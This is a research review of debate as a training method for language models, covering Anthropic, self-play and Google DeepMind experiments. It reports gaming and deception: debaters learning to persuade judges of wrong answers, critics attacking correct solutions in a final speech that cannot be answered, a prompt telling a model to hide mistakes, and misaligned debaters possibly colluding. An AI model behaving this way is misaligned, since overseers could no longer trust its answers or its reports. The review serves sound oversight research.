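*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes how versions of Claude 2 were trained to debate two-choice questions about stories the judge couldn't see. Each debater gave one speech without seeing the other's. Ansh Radhakrishnan, who wrote the update, chose this format because earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds.

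The judge model gave each answer a score, and a debater's reward was its own answer's score minus the other's. If the judge gave answer A an 88% probability of being right, the debater defending A received about 2 and its opponent about −2. In some runs the judge also trained on the correct answers to the training questions.

Judge accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge trained on the same questions without reading any arguments stayed at about 67%. The figures for each stage pool debates between weaker and stronger debaters, so the gain came from training the judge. Stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate.

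Radhakrishnan notes that simultaneous speeches turn debate into a game of imperfect information. A debater trained this way has to prepare for arguments it hasn't seen, and may do best by varying its own arguments, as in the two-argument game. He expected later versions to need several rounds.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* added a second simultaneous round. The debater was a small model, Llama 3 8B, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. The debater first learned to imitate speeches by people and GPT-4. It then trained against itself using a form of direct preference optimization, a method that shows a model pairs of responses and makes it favour the better one:

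1. One debater writes two versions of its opening, and its opponent writes one.
2. Each version leads to a separate debate, in which the first debater again writes two versions of its closing speech.
3. The judge reads the four finished debates and states how likely the first debater's answer is to be right. A closing speech gets the score of its own debate, and an opening gets the average of the two debates that followed it.

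For two speeches with scores r₀ and r₁, the training target is to prefer the first with probability

σ(7(r₀ − r₁)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of 80%. The opponent can answer the opening speech but not the closing one, so this training does not directly penalise a closing claim that a reply would have exposed.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), even though the judge was no longer being trained and no reward depended on the correct answer. A consultant trained the same way convinced the judge about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

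The researchers also tested two arrangements with a consultant on each side. These are the average accuracies over the whole of training:

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Two consultancies, averaged | Each side separately | 72% |
| Two consultancies, read together | Both sides, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides, with replies | 77% |

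Hearing both sides, without any replies, accounts for seven of the nine points in accuracy between consultancy and debate. The judge was also as accurate when each debater gave one speech as when each gave two, so an extra reply again seems to matter little for accuracy, at least with debaters this weak.

Having an opponent may have helped more during training than during judging. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.51 for consultants, so they may have learned what worked on one particular judge. However, consultants trained to give a single speech became more helpful to the judge as they became more persuasive.

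### Training a debater that picks its own answer

In these early runs, training could change how a debater argued but not which answer it argued for. Kenton and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, let the reward shape the answer as well. In their debates, one debater, Alice, solves a competition mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticises her solution. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles and learns from both. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't change during training.

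The judge gives eight independent verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward r is the share of verdicts in her favour. If six of the eight favour her, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets the remaining 0.25.

| Variant | Speeches | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solution | r | No Bob |
| AB | Solution, critique | r | 1 − r |
| ABA | Solution, critique, rebuttal | r for each speech | 1 − r |
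| Verifiable rewards | Solution | 1 if the answer matches the key, otherwise 0 | No Bob |

Variant A is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and is close to open consultancy as Roger defined it. Variant AB is a sequential open debate with Alice as the protagonist. Only the last of the four variants uses the answer key for rewards, so it shows how much the same model can learn when the reward is always accurate.

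Bob's critique is limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and Alice's rebuttal has a limit too. Both debaters can reason privately at greater length. Kenton and colleagues explain that a developer would keep only Alice's first speech after training, much as in the 2018 proposal. Turn order then matters because it affects the solutions Alice learns to write.

### How the critic slowed reward hacking

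A model hacks its reward when it learns to score well without doing the task well. In variant A, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy rose and then fell. She had learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers. Meanwhile, the judge checked less and less, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth:

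MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the wrong and right answers that it rejects. An invented example with 70 right and 30 wrong answers shows how the reward can rise as the judge gets worse:

| | Before hacking | After hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
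| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 |

With Bob present, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Her peak accuracy on new problems was also slightly higher:

| Variant | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 72.6% |
| AB | 74.7% |
| Verifiable rewards | 77.3% |

Debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between an AI judge and an answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that AB has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison used three runs of A, four of AB and one with verifiable rewards.

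They consider the plateau more important than the 2-point gain. Finding the peak in variant A requires an answer key, which a developer would not have for the tasks where debate is most needed. Without one, the developer would probably train past the peak and not notice the loss in accuracy.

Some of the delay in hacking may be due to Alice having had much less training in AB than in A after the same number of steps. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning doesn't easily explain the higher peak, though, and by about 40% of the way through training, neither debater was clearly improving against earlier versions of the other.

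### Bob's instructions and Bob's reward

Bob had one of two prompts. Under the "Honest Broker" prompt, he had to confirm a correct solution and criticise only errors that changed the answer. Under the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, he had to present the strongest evidence against Alice or, if he couldn't find a mistake, point the judge to the part most worth checking without suggesting that the solution was right.

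Early in training Bob often conceded. By the end he rarely did, and his behaviour was the same under both prompts. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but also raised trivial complaints about the wording of the problem.

His reward explains this. Suppose the judge accepts a right answer 95% of the time when Bob agrees with it and 85% of the time when he objects. Bob's reward is then 0.05 if he agrees and 0.15 if he objects, so he loses two thirds of his possible reward by agreeing. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, untrained critics who were free to agree helped some judges accept right answers. Training would probably remove that benefit if the critic's reward is 1 − r. A developer who wants a critic that can agree has to reward agreement.

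Kenton and colleagues tried rewarding Bob for the truth in a separate experiment with fixed solutions and an answer key. He learned to classify Alice's answers reasonably well when his reward depended only on that, but he improved slowly when he had to bring the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too resistant to change.

In any case, they disagree with the Honest Broker prompt's description of Bob. They compare him to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and accept that he may lie as long as Alice's solutions become more reliable. But they were unhappy with how much effort he put into superficial attempts to impress the judge.

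### The last word in AB and ABA

ABA adds a rebuttal to AB, so Alice has the last word instead of Bob. With the standard judge, preliminary runs showed no advantage for ABA. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge, ABA did best, followed by AB and then A, both in Alice's accuracy and in how well the judge's reliability held up. Alice was nearly as accurate when trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal as when trained with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

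A weak judge therefore seems to benefit when the first speaker can answer the critic. It would be a mistake to credit this entirely to the last word, because moving from AB to ABA changes several things:

- Alice speaks last.
- Bob's critique gets a reply.
- The judge reads an additional speech.
- The judge's instructions include a new warning to ignore who spoke last.
- Only a third of the training examples, instead of half, train Alice's first solution.

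Having Alice write her second speech without seeing Bob's critique would separate some of these effects. She would still speak last and at the same length, but she couldn't reply to him. If the judge were then no more reliable than in AB, it would be the reply that mattered. The runs also don't test what happens when the rebuttal is answered, since no variant continues to a second critique.

They also don't show whether simultaneous speeches would work better. Bob can't criticise a solution before it exists, so the simultaneous speeches would have to come later. After the solution and the first critique, both debaters could write closing speeches at the same time. The researchers could compare this with two sequential versions, one where Alice speaks last and one where Bob does, keeping the judge's instructions and the number of speeches the same.

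Such a comparison could also settle why Bob became too strong. Without word limits, he soon won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any possible critique. In the paper, however, they attribute his dominance to the judge's preference for long speeches. The word limits restored the balance without changing what Bob could see, so seeing the solution first was not enough for him to dominate, though it may have made his long critiques more effective.

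### A critic that always spoke last

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the critic spoke last in every debate. One format had a proposal and a critique, like AB. The other added a rebuttal and a final response from the critic (ABAB). The debaters, copies of the open model Qwen3-30B, worked on harder problems from a standard mathematics collection. Llama 3.1 8B was the weaker judge, and the debater model was the stronger one.

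With the weaker judge, both debate formats improved the proposer's accuracy more than training without a critic, though less than training with an answer key. With the stronger judge, all the methods did about equally well, probably because that judge could already recognise nearly all correct solutions.

In the four-speech format, however, the weaker judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn proposals harshly whether or not they were right, and to save its attack for its final speech, which the proposer could not answer. The critic exploited the stronger judge in the same way, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

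It is the clearest example so far of a trained debater using turn order. It also supports the worry that a longer debate doesn't remove the advantage of speaking last without a reply. Wells and colleagues give two causes: the critic always gains from a rejection, and it always moves last. They can't tell how much each contributes because both were present in every debate they ran.

They suggest simultaneous closing statements as a possible remedy. The critic then couldn't tailor its last speech to the proposer's, but the proposer still couldn't answer an attack saved for the end. Giving the proposer the last word, as in ABA, would let it answer but would leave its own closing claims unchallenged. Their other suggestion, a large penalty when the proposer shows that a criticism is baseless, would need a judge who can recognise baseless criticism.

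The proposer kept improving even as the judge accepted its proposals less often. This is possible because the proposer can learn as long as better proposals earn more reward than worse ones. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a right answer is 50 percentage points more likely to be accepted. If the critic exploits the judge and lowers these rates to 45% and 10%, the gap is still 35 points. Most right answers are now rejected, but the proposer still does better by finding them. If the critic drove both rates to zero, the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

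The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues had to restrict the length of its reasoning. The two studies also placed different limits on critics, so the contrast between ABAB and ABA can't be attributed to who spoke last.

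In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove that when debate is used to teach a model, a small number of judging errors can lead to a large error in what the model learns. They also find cases where an adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a given judge. The runs at Google DeepMind suggest one way that errors could spread. Training on only a fifth of the problems hurt a model learning from the answer key more than one learning from the judge, apparently because a weakness in the judge applies to many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

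Recursive protocols can have similar problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover–estimator game and report misaligned incentives even though they matched the rewards to the theory.

### Two solutions and no critic

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions from separate attempts at the same problem. The solution the judge preferred earned 1 and the other earned 0. This works like a one-round, fully open simultaneous debate, though they describe it as a single-player method.

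The model learned to exploit the judge faster than it did in variant A, partly because the two solutions in a pair are often both right or both wrong. If each solution is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%. In those 58% of pairs, the verdict can't reward a correct answer over a wrong one, but the judge still has to choose and may do so on style. The share of such pairs is higher if the two attempts tend to fail on the same problems.

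When Wells and colleagues let both debaters propose solutions, the debaters often wrote essentially the same one, then either agreed or argued about details that didn't matter. The researchers switched to a proposer and a critic because that format guarantees a disagreement.

Two solutions were not enough to protect this judge, although two separate cases had helped the judge in the reading experiments of Arnesen, Rein and Michael. Those debaters were assigned opposing sides, so they never agreed, and each quoted text that the judge couldn't otherwise see. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may add little that the judge can use unless someone compares them.

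### Whether the critic has to learn

If training Bob causes so much trouble, a developer might prefer a fixed critic, but the evidence conflicts. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* found that optimizing the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimizing both. Its debaters, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, worked on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Adding more rounds helped when the proposer had started to exploit the judge.

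In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, by contrast, debates with a fixed critic performed the same as variant A or worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob must learn alongside Alice.

The studies' methods may explain the difference. Choosing the best of several drafts exploits a critic's weaknesses only to a limited extent, while over a long training run Alice can learn which errors a fixed critic misses. A critic that keeps learning may catch up, but it can also learn to exploit the judge. Neither study establishes how much critic training it takes before the harm from exploiting the judge outweighs the benefit of catching more errors.

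### Has anyone run Roger's test?

In a comment on the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, Roger had proposed training a consultant that chooses its own side, to see whether it would defend answers it thinks are wrong. No published experiment appears to have carried out the whole test, but several contain parts of it:

| Experiment | Trained on verdicts | Chooses its answer | Answer compared with the model's own belief |
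|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen, Rein and Michael | Yes | No | No |
| Wells and colleagues, no critic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026), variant A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carro and colleagues (2025) | No | Yes | Yes |

Variant A comes closest. Alice at first became more accurate, as Roger would predict if true answers are easier to defend. Later she defended more wrong answers and was rewarded more for doing so. This is a failure of open consultancy, but not necessarily the one Roger asked about. Alice may have known the right answer and argued for another. She may also have stopped working problems out carefully once persuasion was rewarded as much as correct mathematics.

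To tell these apart, researchers could give the trained model the same problems without a judge and compare its answers with those it defends in debate. They would also need to read its private reasoning, because training might have changed its answers in both settings. A model that works out one answer in private and argues for another would be doing what Roger feared.

His stronger version of the test adds a small reward for bad answers. Kenton and colleagues (2026) instead used a prompt that told Alice to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. During training, she learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as an Alice given the normal prompt. This happened with and without Bob, so training on even a weak judge's verdicts can make a model more truthful for a while. Without Bob, she later exploited the judge. The researchers call this a relatively mild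 test, since an instruction is easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.

The reading experiments suggest how strong the push towards truth might be. Before its training on verdicts, the debater in the study by Arnesen, Rein and Michael would have chosen the correct side on 66% of questions. On the other 34%, the judge was right in 65.7% of assigned debates and 56.7% of consultancies. From these figures one can work out what the model would have gained, on average, by switching to the truth on the questions it got wrong:

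| Format | Judge accepts the true answer | Judge accepts the false answer | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 65.7% | 34.3% | 31 points |
| Consultancy | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | 13 points |

The consultancy figure is twice the margin by which accuracy exceeds 50%. Both formats would have rewarded the model for correcting itself, and debate would have done so more than twice as strongly. But these are averages, and the false answer still won about a third of these debates.

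In *Open consultancy*, Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on this kind of reading question if the consultant trained with reinforcement learning. He put the probability at 50% for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On mathematics, Alice learned more with a critic than without one, which is some evidence against his forecast. But the forecast was about other tasks and debate with assigned sides, and nobody seems to have tested it under those conditions.

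His proposal also concerns models that may already be scheming. Kenton and colleagues do not claim that debate training would work on such models. They assume that the model starts out aligned enough not to collude with its copy, and warn that two misaligned debaters could easily cooperate to fool the judge. All of these runs started with a well-behaved model, so they can show whether the rewards make it misbehave, but not whether the rewards would correct a model that was hiding its aims from the beginning.
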